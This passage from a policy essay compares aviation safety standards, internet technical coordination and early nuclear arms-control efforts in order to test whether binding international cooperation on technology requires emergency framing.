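ICAO keeps its technical rules in nineteen annexes to the Convention, on subjects such as pilots' licences, airworthiness and accident investigation. The annexes contain standards, which a state must either follow or formally opt out of, and recommended practices, which are advice.

A new standard usually begins as a proposal from a state, a panel of experts or an accident inquiry. The Air Navigation Commission, a group of specialists nominated by governments, examines the proposal and makes a recommendation to the Council, ICAO's governing body of 36 states. The Council adopts the standard by a two-thirds vote and sends it to all members. It then takes effect without ratification by national parliaments, normally within three months, unless a majority of members register disapproval.

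ICAO cannot give orders to airlines, so each state writes ICAO's standards into its own law. The state's aviation authority then certifies aircraft, licenses crews and inspects airlines under that law. Article 33 requires other states to recognise those certificates and licences, as long as the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. A Kenyan airline can therefore fly to Paris without France recertifying its aircraft and pilots. If Kenya's requirements fell below the minimum, France would no longer have to recognise its certificates and licences.

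### How far the rules bind

Under Article 38, a state that finds a standard impracticable, or thinks it necessary to do something different, only has to notify ICAO, which tells the other states. The state does not need anyone's approval, and after an amendment to a standard it has sixty days to give notice. Panama went further and signed the Convention with a reservation that the annexes were "recommendations only, and not binding obligations", which suggests that it thought others might read them as binding. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls the standards "presumptively binding" in *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, a guide to how it assesses other countries. That seems about right, since a standard binds a state until the state gives notice that it will do otherwise.

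Opting out can restrict where a state's aircraft may fly, however. If an aircraft fell short of an international airworthiness standard when its home state certified it, its certificate must list the failings, and it may fly abroad only with the permission of each state it enters. States cannot opt out of ICAO's rules of the air over the high seas. The treaty's own penalties are otherwise limited. The Council reports breaches to the members, and a state that defies the final ruling in a dispute loses its vote. Any state can leave the treaty on a year's notice.

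For decades nobody checked systematically whether governments were doing what they had agreed to do. The United States began doing so in 1992. Its assessment programme rates countries rather than airlines, based on whether the national authority has adequate laws, enough trained inspectors and the power to make airlines fix problems. A country that fails on any one of eight such elements goes into Category 2. Its airlines may keep their existing American services but may not start new ones or begin codesharing, an arrangement in which one airline sells seats on another's flight as its own. The Federal Aviation Administration bases the programme on Article 6 and on safety clauses in agreements with individual countries. It began publishing the ratings in 1994. Under a policy announced in the Federal Register (2022), it now freezes a country's American services as soon as it gives notice of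 a reassessment.

ICAO began its own mandatory audits in 1999. Auditors score each state on how fully it has set up an effective oversight system, and they call the most serious failings "significant safety concerns". If a state leaves one unresolved, ICAO marks the country with a red flag on its website. ICAO cannot stop the country's airlines from flying, but other governments can, and the flag gives them a reason to do so.

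The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. National safety experts advise on each revision, relying mainly on ICAO's standards. In June 2026 the list barred 154 airlines, 126 of them from 16 countries whose authorities the EU considered too weak to supervise any airline properly. The European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) announced that every airline from Kyrgyzstan had come off the list, in recognition of progress over twenty years. The ban also deters passengers who are free to ignore it, such as those booking flights outside Europe. According to the Commission, only 8 percent of Europeans would go ahead with booking a listed airline.

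### Thailand's downgrade and recovery

ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015, about ten years after its previous assessment. The auditors made 572 findings, including 33 significant safety concerns, mainly about how the country certified its airlines. ICAO informed other governments in March, before announcing anything publicly. Within days Japan had blocked new flights by Thai airlines, Gecker (2015) reported in *Thai airlines face scrutiny over safety, bans on new flights*. South Korea soon did the same. Flights already scheduled could continue if the airlines did not change aircraft type.

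The restrictions came as airlines were about to add flights for Thailand's April new year holiday. Several airlines cancelled services, and the Bangkok Post put the number of Thai travellers affected in the tens of thousands. The restrictions hit new long-haul budget airlines hardest. One of them, NokScoot, had not yet flown a scheduled service when they took effect, according to CAPA's *NokScoot and Thai AirAsia X set back by new ICAO-driven restrictions*. The national carrier, Thai Airways, kept its regular flights but had to undergo extra inspections by foreign authorities. In a statement quoted by ch-aviation, it said it now relied on those authorities for the oversight that its own government could not credibly provide.

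ICAO red-flagged Thailand on 18 June 2015. Prime Minister Prayut Chan-o-cha used the military junta's special powers to speed up reforms. On 1 October the government broke up its Department of Civil Aviation, which had regulated aviation while also running airports and investigating accidents. Regulation went to a new body, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT). British experts arrived the following April, and in September 2016 the authority began requiring every Thai airline that flew abroad to requalify for its operating certificate, according to a CAAT timeline (2017). ICAO removed the flag on 6 October 2017. CAAT's *Thailand red flag lifted* (2017) reports that eleven airlines had new certificates by then.

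Most of the 572 findings were still open at that point, and Thailand's audit score had risen only from 34 to 41 percent. It reached 65 percent in 2019, according to CAAT. The Bangladesh Monitor's *Thailand scores high in ICAO aviation safety audit* reported a preliminary score of 91 percent in the 2025 audit for the areas under CAAT's control, against a world average of 70.5 percent.

Thailand took much longer to satisfy the United States, which had put it in Category 2 in 2015, citing a shortage of technical officers and problems with certifying the transport of hazardous goods. The United States restored the higher rating only on 22 April 2025, after the Thai authority had corrected another 36 findings. ch-aviation noted that no airline was flying between the two countries by then.

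Thailand took a little over two years to clear the flag that had made it lose flights to Japan and South Korea, and almost ten to recover an American rating that mattered less to its airlines. This fits the idea that lost business drives reform, but doesn't prove it. VnExpress' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* reports that Thailand had hoped to regain the American rating by 2018, and the pandemic hit before it did.

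The episode does not fit neatly with either side of the argument about emergencies. The Thai government used exceptional powers to meet a technical standard, but its officials were trying to rescue airlines and a tourist trade that employed millions of people. Other governments had threatened these industries by applying ordinary rules. Japan's aviation bureau blocked the flights without needing to be convinced that survival was at stake.

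### The accident record

In 2025 airlines carried about 5 billion passengers on 38 million scheduled flights. ICAO counted 85 accidents, or 2.2 per million departures. Four were fatal, killing 387 people, about one death for every 13 million passengers. Most of those deaths came from one crash on 12 June, when an Air India Boeing 787 lost power after take-off from Ahmedabad. The crash killed 260 people, 19 of them on the ground, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

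Fatal accidents are so rare that one year's figures are a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 accident rate was lower than in 2024 but higher than in 2023, when ICAO (2025) counted 66 accidents and 72 deaths. The figures also depend on counting rules. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents the airlines, counted eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths in 2025, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*. By any of these counts, flying is extremely safe.

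It is hard to say how much of that safety is due to the treaty. Jet engines became more reliable, simulators improved pilots' training, and instruments that warn of high ground became standard equipment. Engineers would have invented most of this without ICAO, though its standards helped spread it. A few manufacturers build most of the world's airliners, so a fix in one factory reaches airlines everywhere, including those in states with weak regulators. That may partly explain why flying can be so safe while the average state scores only 69 percent on ICAO's audits.

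The FAA makes a stronger claim for its own programme. Its first assessments found deficiencies in two-thirds of the national authorities it examined, whereas 90 percent of rated countries now meet the standards. The agency calls this "broad evidence of the program's effectiveness". However, some of the improvement may come from how it compiles the list of rated countries. The FAA drops countries whose airlines no longer serve the American market and whose authorities have stopped dealing with it, so a country that fails and gives up is eventually no longer counted. The ratings also measure laws and inspectors rather than crashes. Outside pressure has probably made governments supervise their airlines better, as it did in Thailand, and better supervision has probably prevented some accidents, though nobody can count them.

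### A treaty from wartime

The treaty contains security language that a defender of the emergency claim could cite. The preamble states that the abuse of civil aviation "can become a threat to the general security". Article 93 let a former enemy state join only with the consent of every country it had attacked in the Second World War. The delegates had lived through years of bombing, and governments had worried since the 1920s that a rival's airline could conceal an air force.

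That fear concerned the military use of aircraft. The annexes deal with crashes, and the Convention does not describe crashes as a threat to anyone's survival. It speaks of the "safe and orderly growth" of aviation, which is the language of managing a risk. Where delegates did see national survival at stake, they kept the common rules out:

- Article 3 excludes aircraft in military, customs and police service. It asks only that governments have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they regulate their own.
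- Article 9 lets a state close parts of its airspace for reasons of military necessity.
- Article 89 frees states from the Convention's terms in wartime, and extends the same freedom to any state that declares a national emergency and notifies the Council.

Under Article 89, an emergency suspends states' obligations, whereas the claim that binding cooperation requires emergency framing assumes that alarm creates them. Governments could accept detailed rules for airliners partly because the rules did not apply to their military aircraft.

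Article 8 is the closest the 1944 text comes to limiting a technology. It forbids flying a pilotless aircraft over another state without that state's special permission. The parties to the Paris Convention had agreed on a version of this rule in 1929, so it did not originate in the war, although German flying bombs had been hitting London since June 1944.

The war may also have helped by producing thousands of transport aircraft and trained pilots, and by making governments more willing to found institutions. It would have had these effects even if nobody at Chicago had mentioned security.

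### Rules from accidents and rules from outrages

Most later rules came from inquiries, incident reports and new equipment. Under Article 26, if a foreign aircraft crashes and anyone dies or is seriously hurt, the state where it crashed must investigate. That state must also admit observers from the state that registered the aircraft and send that state the findings. Annex 13, which ICAO adopted in 1951, adds that the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame. Investigators send recommendations to whoever can act on them, including ICAO.

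The rule on collision alarms is an example of this process. Modern airliners carry a device that detects another aircraft on a converging path and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. In January 2001 two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people aboard nearly collided because one crew obeyed an air traffic controller instead of the device, which had told them to do the opposite. On 1 July 2002 the same conflict arose over Überlingen in southern Germany, and two aircraft collided, killing 71 people. That month, Japanese investigators asked ICAO to clarify which instruction takes priority. In November 2003 ICAO amended its procedures so that crews follow the device even when a controller contradicts it.

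Many of the people killed in the disaster were children, but the response was routine. Specialists identified the fault and reworded a procedure, and no government had to declare an emergency. The main weakness of this way of making rules is that it depends on investigators finishing their work, and IATA complains that late reports are holding back improvements.

Governments were more frightened when they made rules on hijacking. Hijackers seized or tried to seize about eighty aircraft in 1969. In September 1970 Palestinian militants took several airliners and blew up three of them, with no one aboard, on a desert airstrip in Jordan. That December, governments meeting in The Hague adopted a convention that obliges states to make hijacking a serious crime and either to extradite hijackers or to submit their cases for prosecution. ICAO's lawyers had finished a draft before the September hijackings,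 so the alarm did not create the idea, but it seems to have made governments act faster. The Hague Convention took effect within ten months, whereas a weaker treaty on crimes aboard aircraft, signed in Tokyo in 1963 before the wave of hijackings, had taken six years.

Alarm over hijacking did not persuade governments to accept penalties for states that sheltered hijackers. The United States and Canada wanted joint sanctions against such states, including the loss of air services, but conferences in Rome in 1973 ended without agreement on any such scheme. In 1974 ICAO adopted an annex on security under the same Council voting rule as any other annex, and states had the same right to opt out.

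On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. President Reagan called it a crime against humanity. ICAO's members held an extraordinary assembly and in May 1984, after eight months of outrage, unanimously adopted Article 3 *bis*, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. This outright prohibition is much closer to a binding limit than anything in the technical annexes.

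The article then took fourteen years to gather enough ratifications, and came into force in October 1998. In the meantime, an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290. Many lawyers thought that international law already forbade such attacks, so the article may have changed the wording of the law more than its content. ICAO used its ordinary procedure to tighten the rules on how fighters should intercept airliners, and finished by 1986.

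These cases give some support to the modest claim that alarm helps. It led governments to negotiate quickly and agree on texts with firm language. But the routine procedure produced rules at least as fast, and much of the regime's force comes from measures that had little to do with hijackings or the Soviet shooting down of an airliner, including the American assessments, ICAO's audits and the European list.

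### Whether states wanted safe flight anyway

An obvious objection is that all this was easy, because airlines lose customers when aircraft crash and every government wants its cities connected to the rest of the world. If so, the regime would be shallow, as Downs and his colleagues use the word.

Much of the annexes to the Chicago Convention covers matters that pose a coordination game, such as radio procedures, runway markings and map symbols. A state that invented its own runway markings would mainly endanger flights at its own airports.

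Oversight is different, because inspectors cost money and passengers cannot see whether they are doing their job. Suppose that proper inspection costs a government 10 a year, and that its own citizens gain 6 in safety while foreigners who fly on its airlines or live beneath their routes gain 7. The total gain of 13 justifies the cost, but a government that counts only its own citizens' gain is 4 better off if it skimps. It will pay for the inspectors only if skimping puts more than 4 of business at risk. Other countries can create that risk by restricting access to their markets, as the ozone treaty does with its ban on trade with outsiders. The threat is unusually credible because a country that keeps out badly supervised airlines protects its own passengers, whereas retaliatory tariffs usually hurt the country that imposes them.

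The history supports this view better than it supports the objection. Nearly fifty years after the Chicago conference, most of the authorities that the FAA first examined were not meeting their obligations. Thailand depended on foreign tourists and had strong reasons to want a good safety reputation, yet it reorganised its regulator only after other countries had blocked its flights. This pressure falls mostly on smaller states, since few governments are in a position to shut out American airlines, but large states sometimes face it too. After two crashes had killed 346 people, China and the European Union grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 while the FAA still insisted that it was safe, and the FAA reversed its position within days.

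The objection does succeed on a narrower point. No government had to fly less, because the Convention does not cap the number of flights or forbid any type of aircraft. Meeting the standards costs far less than the access they secure is worth, so states never had to choose between safety and a technology they badly wanted. A crash also does not endanger the world as ozone loss did.

Aviation therefore refutes the belief that governments must be frightened before they will admit foreign auditors, publish their failings or lose business over a safety rule. They have done all three for passenger aircraft, though they would not accept even the common rules for military aircraft. This belief often accompanies a stricter claim, that states will not cap or forbid a globally dangerous technology without an emergency. Aviation does not refute the stricter claim, because it is an example of states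 agreeing to standards rather than limits.

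## Technical coordination of the internet

Unlike aviation's standards, the rules that let one computer reach another across the internet do not rest on a treaty. Engineers write them, and the owners of tens of thousands of separate networks follow them because they want to be connected. The arrangement has lasted about forty years and continued after the American government stopped supervising part of it. Rivals such as the United States and China have used the same protocols for most of that time. Sceptics of the claim that binding cooperation requires emergency framing therefore like the example, though it is unclear whether it includes anything that counts as a limit.

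### Who does what

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which first met in 1986, writes protocols, the shared procedures by which machines exchange data. It has no formal membership. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and the group adopts a text when its chairs judge that it has "rough consensus". Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, distinguishes this from majority rule. Chairs sometimes ask a room to hum for one option and then for another, to gauge opinion without counting votes. They must then check that the group has addressed each technical objection. In Resnick's view, five people with a good argument can outweigh a hundred who have not answered it.

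The internet needs a central register of names and numbers, because two networks cannot both use the same address. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit founded in 1998, maintains this register by performing the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) functions. The register covers top-level domains such as .com and .fr, large blocks of addresses for regional registries to distribute, and the code numbers that protocols use.

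The IETF cannot make network operators, browser makers or equipment vendors adopt its standards, and they have ignored many.

### One standard from draft to use

When a browser opens a secure page, it and the website's server have to agree on a secret key over a connection that others may be watching. For years most browsers and servers used a method based on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. A newer method, ML-KEM, is meant to resist such a computer. Four engineers proposed running both methods and combining the results, so that an eavesdropper would have to break both.

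The IETF's public log lists every step that the proposal *Post-quantum hybrid ECDHE-MLKEM Key Agreement for TLSv1.3* went through. It became a working-group draft in March 2025. It expired in September because nobody had updated it, and the engineers proposing it posted a new version five days later. In January 2026 the whole IETF had two weeks to comment. In February a member of the steering group that gives final approval held up the draft over how it listed one reference, and the engineers fixed the listing within a week. The steering group approved the draft on 11 February.

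The working group had failed to agree on whether to mark any of the three variants as "recommended" in IANA's register. According to the approval notice, the IESG's *Protocol Action* (2026), all three went forward marked N for no. By May the group had agreed to recommend one of them, and the IETF held a second comment period and a second ballot to change that variant's N to a Y. It published the standard, *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (2026), on 10 August. IANA recorded the number 4588 for the recommended variant, so that any browser and server exchanging that number use it to identify the same variant.

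Chrome and Firefox had supported that variant since before the February approval. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, reported in *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) that most of the human traffic it handled was using post-quantum encryption by late October 2025, more than nine months before the formal standard was published. Companies had already adopted the method because it worked and their counterparts were adopting it too.

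### The end of American oversight

Until 2016 ICANN performed the IANA functions under a contract with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce. The Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* describes NTIA's authority as limited, though it arguably gave the US government more influence over the domain name system than any other government had. On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it would hand its role to a "multistakeholder" community of companies, engineers, user groups and governments.

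ICANN (2016) said the United States had been committed to the handover since 1998. Edward Snowden's June 2013 revelations about the extent of American surveillance probably influenced the timing. That October the heads of ICANN, the IETF and several similar bodies publicly called for a faster transition.

Opponents of the handover used security language. Some members of Congress called it a giveaway that could let authoritarian regimes seize control of the internet. In August 2016 NTIA told ICANN that it would let the contract lapse "barring any significant impediment". Four American states sued to stop it, but a federal court in Texas rejected their request. *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract* (Strickling, 2016) confirmed that the contract expired on 1 October. An ICANN affiliate called Public Technical Identifiers now does the work the contract covered,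 according to Digital Watch's *IANA stewardship transition* (2016). Verisign, which maintains the master list of top-level domains, continued to do so under a contract with ICANN.

The United States gave up a formal power after two years of committee work, despite objections that this endangered the country. Ten years later, no government has taken control of the register. But American officials had called their role largely symbolic, so the concession was shallow in the sense used by Downs and his colleagues.

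### Why nobody has to be forced

Most technical coordination of the internet is a coordination game, as defined in the opening section. A network that invented its own addresses could not reach any other. Even governments that censor heavily tend to use the common protocols. China blocks thousands of foreign sites, but its networks use the same addressing and routing as everyone else's because its exporters and banks need to be reachable.

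A recent change of cryptographic key shows how little enforcement this coordination needs. Operators of the domain name system can sign its records to prevent forgery, and all the signatures trace back to a single top-level key, which ICANN replaces from time to time. Verisign's *2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* warned that from 11 October 2026 the top-level records would carry signatures from the new key only. Any server that checked signatures but had not installed the new key would then be unable to look up names. After about 500 days of preparation, more than 95 percent of the servers that report their status had the new key. Nobody had to inspect the servers or threaten penalties, because customers of any operator that fell behind would have complained within minutes.

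This only works for things a network needs in order to communicate. A network can go without many security measures and stay connected, while others suffer the harm.

### Measures that mostly help other people

Routing is the best example. Each network announces to neighbouring networks which addresses it can deliver traffic to, and by default they accept the announcement without checking it. In February 2008 Pakistan's main telecoms company tried to block YouTube inside the country by announcing a false route to it. The announcement spread to networks abroad, and YouTube became unreachable in much of the world for about two hours.

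Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* describes the two steps of the remedy. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce it, and other networks then reject announcements that contradict the record. Signing mainly protects the signer, while checking mainly protects other people's addresses, although it also keeps the checker's customers from being misdirected. Checking also risks dropping legitimate traffic, and *Routing security in APAC* (2026), from the Asia-Pacific address registry APNIC, reports that operators put it off for fear of this.

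Adoption follows the benefits fairly closely. The table's routing figures come from Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes*, its domain name figures from APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), and its web encryption figure from heise online's *Cloudflare Report*.

| Measure | Who gains when one operator adopts it | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting web connections | The site and its visitors | Over 95% of connections (2025) |
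| Signing one's own routes | Mainly the signer | 67% of address blocks (July 2026) |
| Checking other networks' routes | Mainly the holders of other addresses | 12.3% of networks fully protected by it; 36.2% not protected at all (2023) |
| Signing one's domain name | Visitors whose provider checks signatures | 7% of names (2025) |
| Checking domain signatures | The provider's users, for the few signed names | 36% of queries (2025) |

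The rows use different units, and the route-checking figures are older than the rest, so small differences between rows mean little. But the gap between signing and checking routes is large, and APNIC finds the same pattern worldwide.

Another problem is that signing domain names and checking the signatures are each nearly useless without the other. If queries were spread evenly over names, a signature would protect a lookup only when the name was among the 7 percent that are signed and the query among the 36 percent that are checked, or about 2.5 percent of the time. Popular names get more queries, so the true figure could be quite different, but a domain owner deciding whether to sign must still consider that a signature protects only the lookups that are checked. The owner also bears the risk, because a botched signature can take the site offline, and after twenty years most owners have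 not signed their names.

Financial incentives and automation both help adoption. In 2023, APNIC Labs reported that owners had signed about 60 percent of Dutch names, where the registry had offered financial incentives, compared with 4.3 percent of names under .com. Several European registries have introduced automation. Registries for generic domains such as .com need ICANN's approval to do so and were still waiting for it in February 2026, so the coordinating body was itself delaying adoption.

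The routing figures look better on closer inspection. Kentik finds that false routes now seldom spread beyond a third of the internet, because many of the largest networks reject them. A few big operators can provide most of the protection for everyone, and their customers would notice a failure. Big changes can also happen quickly. Between April and July 2026, China's national registry raised the share of Chinese routes with signed records from 4 to 81 percent. No treaty required this, and Kentik reports no emergency behind it. But China was signing its own routes, which is the half of the job that directly benefits whoever does it.

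### How browser makers punish certificate issuers

Web encryption is the case where alarm most plausibly helped, but goodwill alone did not bring it to 95 percent. After Snowden's disclosures, the IETF declared in May 2014 that mass surveillance was an attack on the network and that protocol designers should counter it. Free certificates became available the following year. From 2018, Google's Chrome browser labelled unencrypted sites "not secure", which gave their owners a commercial reason to switch.

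Browser makers have much more power over the companies that issue certificates. A certificate confirms that a website belongs to whoever claims to run it, and each browser or operating system comes with a list of trusted issuers. If Google, Apple, Mozilla or Microsoft removes an issuer, visitors to its customers' websites see a full-page warning, and those customers immediately leave the issuer.

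In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, created more than 500 false certificates, and someone used one to spy on Gmail users in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company was bankrupt within weeks. In 2017 Google announced that it would phase out trust in certificates from Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, after years of careless issuing. Symantec sold its certificate business a few months later. Entrust also sold its certificate business after a similar announcement in 2024.

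The threat also lets browser makers set rules. In 2019 certificate issuers voted down a proposal to cut the maximum life of a certificate from a little over two years to about thirteen months. The following February, Apple said its devices would reject longer-lived certificates anyway, and the industry complied by September. Since March 2026 issuers have also had to check domain signatures, where they exist, before granting a certificate. This adds a little value to domain signing, a voluntary measure that had made little progress in twenty years.

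Even a government can be subject to this power. In 2019 Kazakhstan told its citizens to install a state certificate that would have let officials read their encrypted traffic. It suspended the scheme that August, calling it a test, and Google, Apple and Mozilla then blocked the certificate in their browsers.

This resembles the way states enforce aviation standards, by refusing access to a market that the other side cannot do without. Here, though, companies refuse the access, and no state has consented to the rules. Some governments dislike that, and a 2024 EU regulation requires browsers to recognise certificates from issuers that member states have approved, despite objections from Mozilla and several hundred security researchers.

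### When governments treated the network as a security matter

In December 2012, members of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, met in Dubai to revise a 1988 telecommunications treaty. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted the treaty to recognise a larger role for governments in running the internet, and many delegations wanted clauses on network security. Opponents of these proposals were alarmed too. A week and a half before the conference ended, the US House of Representatives voted 397 to 0 to oppose giving the UN control of the internet.

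Russia and its partners withdrew their boldest proposals. The final text included an article under which states "endeavour" to ensure the security of their networks, another on spam, and a non-binding resolution on the internet. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did. The other 55 included the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and most of the EU, and the old treaty continued to govern their dealings with the signatories.

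Talks at the UN about what states may do to each other online have produced wider agreement but weaker commitments. In 2015 a group of experts from twenty governments, including the United States, Russia and China, endorsed eleven voluntary norms, such as not damaging another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The next group failed to agree on a report in June 2017, a month after the WannaCry ransomware outbreak. Later rounds reaffirmed the norms, and in July 2025 governments agreed to set up a permanent forum for discussing them.

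Governments have accepted binding duties on cybercrime. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 requires its members to outlaw hacking and to help each other obtain evidence, but Russia, China and India have not joined. Russia campaigned for a UN alternative, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. More than sixty states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not.

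The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) recommends the ozone treaty as a model for holding states accountable online, because its parties have measurable duties and report on them every year. States have accepted nothing similar for their own hacking. They were already describing the internet in terms of national security, so a lack of security framing cannot explain why. In most of these talks each government wanted protection from the others, which fits Sears's view that security framing divides great powers. It also fits the simpler explanation that intelligence agencies want to keep their ability to break into foreign networks.

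### The post-quantum transition

The replacement of older encryption is a useful test because security agencies have been involved throughout, and because the order of events is clear.

A large quantum computer could break the cryptographic methods that protect most communications. No such machine exists yet, but an adversary can store encrypted messages today and read them once it has one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology opened a public competition for new methods in 2016. Cryptographers around the world submitted 82 candidates and spent years trying to break each other's. The institute chose four in 2022 and published standards for three of them, including ML-KEM, in August 2024.

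Cloudflare recounts a scare that April, when a researcher announced a quantum algorithm that seemed to threaten the mathematics behind the leading candidates. Specialists found a fatal error after ten days. Nobody suspended the process, and the standards came out four months later.

Governments set deadlines for the move to quantum-resistant encryption. In 2022 the US National Security Agency (NSA) set dates between 2030 and 2033 for the most sensitive American systems, and Washington set 2035 for the whole federal government. Britain, Australia and the EU later chose dates in the same range. In 2026 an executive order brought the federal deadline forward to 2030 (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Google and Cloudflare had already set themselves a target of 2029.

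On 2 December 2026 the NSA disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and urged operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. It also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted communications and that some equipment bought today might be impossible to secure later, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. Its chief technology officer said the existing deadlines "aren't optional," according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

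Two days before the NSA's warning, the AI company Anthropic published a separate result that slightly weakens the mathematical case for ML-KEM but poses no practical threat. The result makes the IETF engineers' caution look sensible, since their standard protects a connection as long as either of its two methods remains secure.

Officials used urgent language but did not declare an emergency. American agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", and Britain kept its timetable. About 70 percent of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection by then, so the warnings cannot explain that adoption.

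Alarm may matter more for the work that remains. Upgrading encryption was fairly easy because a few companies could deliver it through software updates. Replacing the signatures that prove identity is harder because it involves long-lived keys, outside suppliers and the whole certificate system, according to SiliconANGLE's (2026) report on Cloudflare's plans. Operators must also switch off the old methods, or an attacker can trick machines into using them. Those who have been putting off the expense may respond to an official warning, but after a few days it is too soon to tell.

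### Is any of this a binding limit?

The internet is good evidence that rivals can cooperate for decades on a technology they all depend on without anyone first declaring an emergency. Its protocols and registers grew out of routine work, and the most prominent security arguments about them, in 2012 and 2016, were against changing who was in charge.

Binding limits on states are much harder to find. The IETF's standards are voluntary. ICANN's contracts bind the registries that sign them, and browser makers can put a certificate issuer out of business, but these powers constrain companies. The American post-quantum deadlines bind federal agencies and their suppliers under domestic law, which the United States can change on its own. The Dubai treaty binds states, but only to "endeavour". The cybercrime conventions go further. Like the 1970 hijacking convention, they oblige governments to punish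 private wrongdoers but do not restrict governments' own use of the technology.

The case therefore fails the second condition for a counterexample, that states accepted a binding limit. A defender of the necessity claim could add that there are no binding limits at all on hacking by states, the part of the subject most like an arms race. That is consistent with the claim, but it could also be explained by a prisoner's dilemma in which cheating is hard to detect. The ozone treaty's parties could detect cheating by sampling the air, whereas a government that breaks into a foreign network can often go unnoticed for months and then deny it.

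## Atomic energy and biological weapons: risks framed as security from the start

Governments have treated nuclear and biological weapons as matters of national survival from the beginning, so neither can be a clean counterexample to the claim that binding limits need emergency framing. But governments took the danger seriously in all four attempts at control, and the results differed. If alarm mattered most, the attempt that followed Hiroshima should have done best. Instead it collapsed, while the other three produced treaties that are still in force.

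### Sears's theory

Nathan Sears tried to explain this pattern in his University of Toronto dissertation, which he defended in October 2022 (Lecavalier 2023) and which is usually dated to 2023. He asked why states fail to find the will and resources to remove dangers that could end civilisation. Securitization usually concerns threats to a nation. Scholars call it macrosecuritization when something larger than a nation is under threat, and Sears studied attempts to make states protect humanity as a whole. No world government exists to accept such an appeal, so in his theory the great powers decide together whether it succeeds.

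Leaders hear two competing accounts of the same danger. In humanity securitization, the weapon itself is the enemy, and mutual restraint looks sensible even at some cost to sovereignty. In national securitization, the enemy is a rival who might get the weapon first, and the sensible response is to get ahead. The first account makes joint action possible and the second puts national power first, and Sears thought three conditions decided which one wins:

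- how stable the distribution of power among states is;
- how much influence the groups promoting each account, such as scientists or military officials, have over their own government, and what those groups want;
- what political leaders themselves believe about the threats they face.

Sears surveyed ten episodes, which Deogin lists. He counted four as at least partial successes: the ozone hole, the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, and nuclear winter (the prospect that smoke from burning cities would darken the sky and ruin harvests). The failures were the international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the later "climate emergency", biodiversity loss and artificial intelligence. Sears studied three episodes in full: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014.

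### The plan for international control of atomic energy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) recounts that, before anyone had tested a bomb, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to consider international control. In August 1945 two bombs killed more than 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The following January the United Nations General Assembly, in its first resolution, set up a commission to work out how to eliminate atomic weapons.

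The American proposal began as a report by a group led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a public official, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer among its advisers. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a history posted on the online forum LessWrong, the group concluded that inspection alone would not work because inspectors would have to tell peaceful plants from military ones that used the same materials. The group therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international agency that would control the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onward and run every dangerous plant itself. Anyone else operating such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place.

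President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch added penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. On 14 June 1946 he told the members of the United Nations that they had to "make a choice between the quick and the dead". The speech is an unusually clear example of a government presenting a technology as a threat to everyone. *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) uses the quoted words as an epigraph.

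Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban the weapons and destroy existing ones, then work out controls. The commission endorsed the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The argument went on until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, and the commission closed in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, got much weaker powers.

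This is some of the strongest historical evidence against the claim that enough alarm will produce a treaty. One possible reply is that the alarm never reached the people whose decisions mattered, which is roughly the view of *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article that builds on Sears. According to the author's summary, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, people disagreed at the time about whether the bomb endangered humanity or called for extraordinary measures. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. The doubters had some grounds for doubt, since the United States owned about nine bombs in mid-1946. Even the visible support was unreliable. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that backing for such radical schemes can be "tenuous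 and cynical". The United States exploded two more bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the negotiations.

### Why fear did not help

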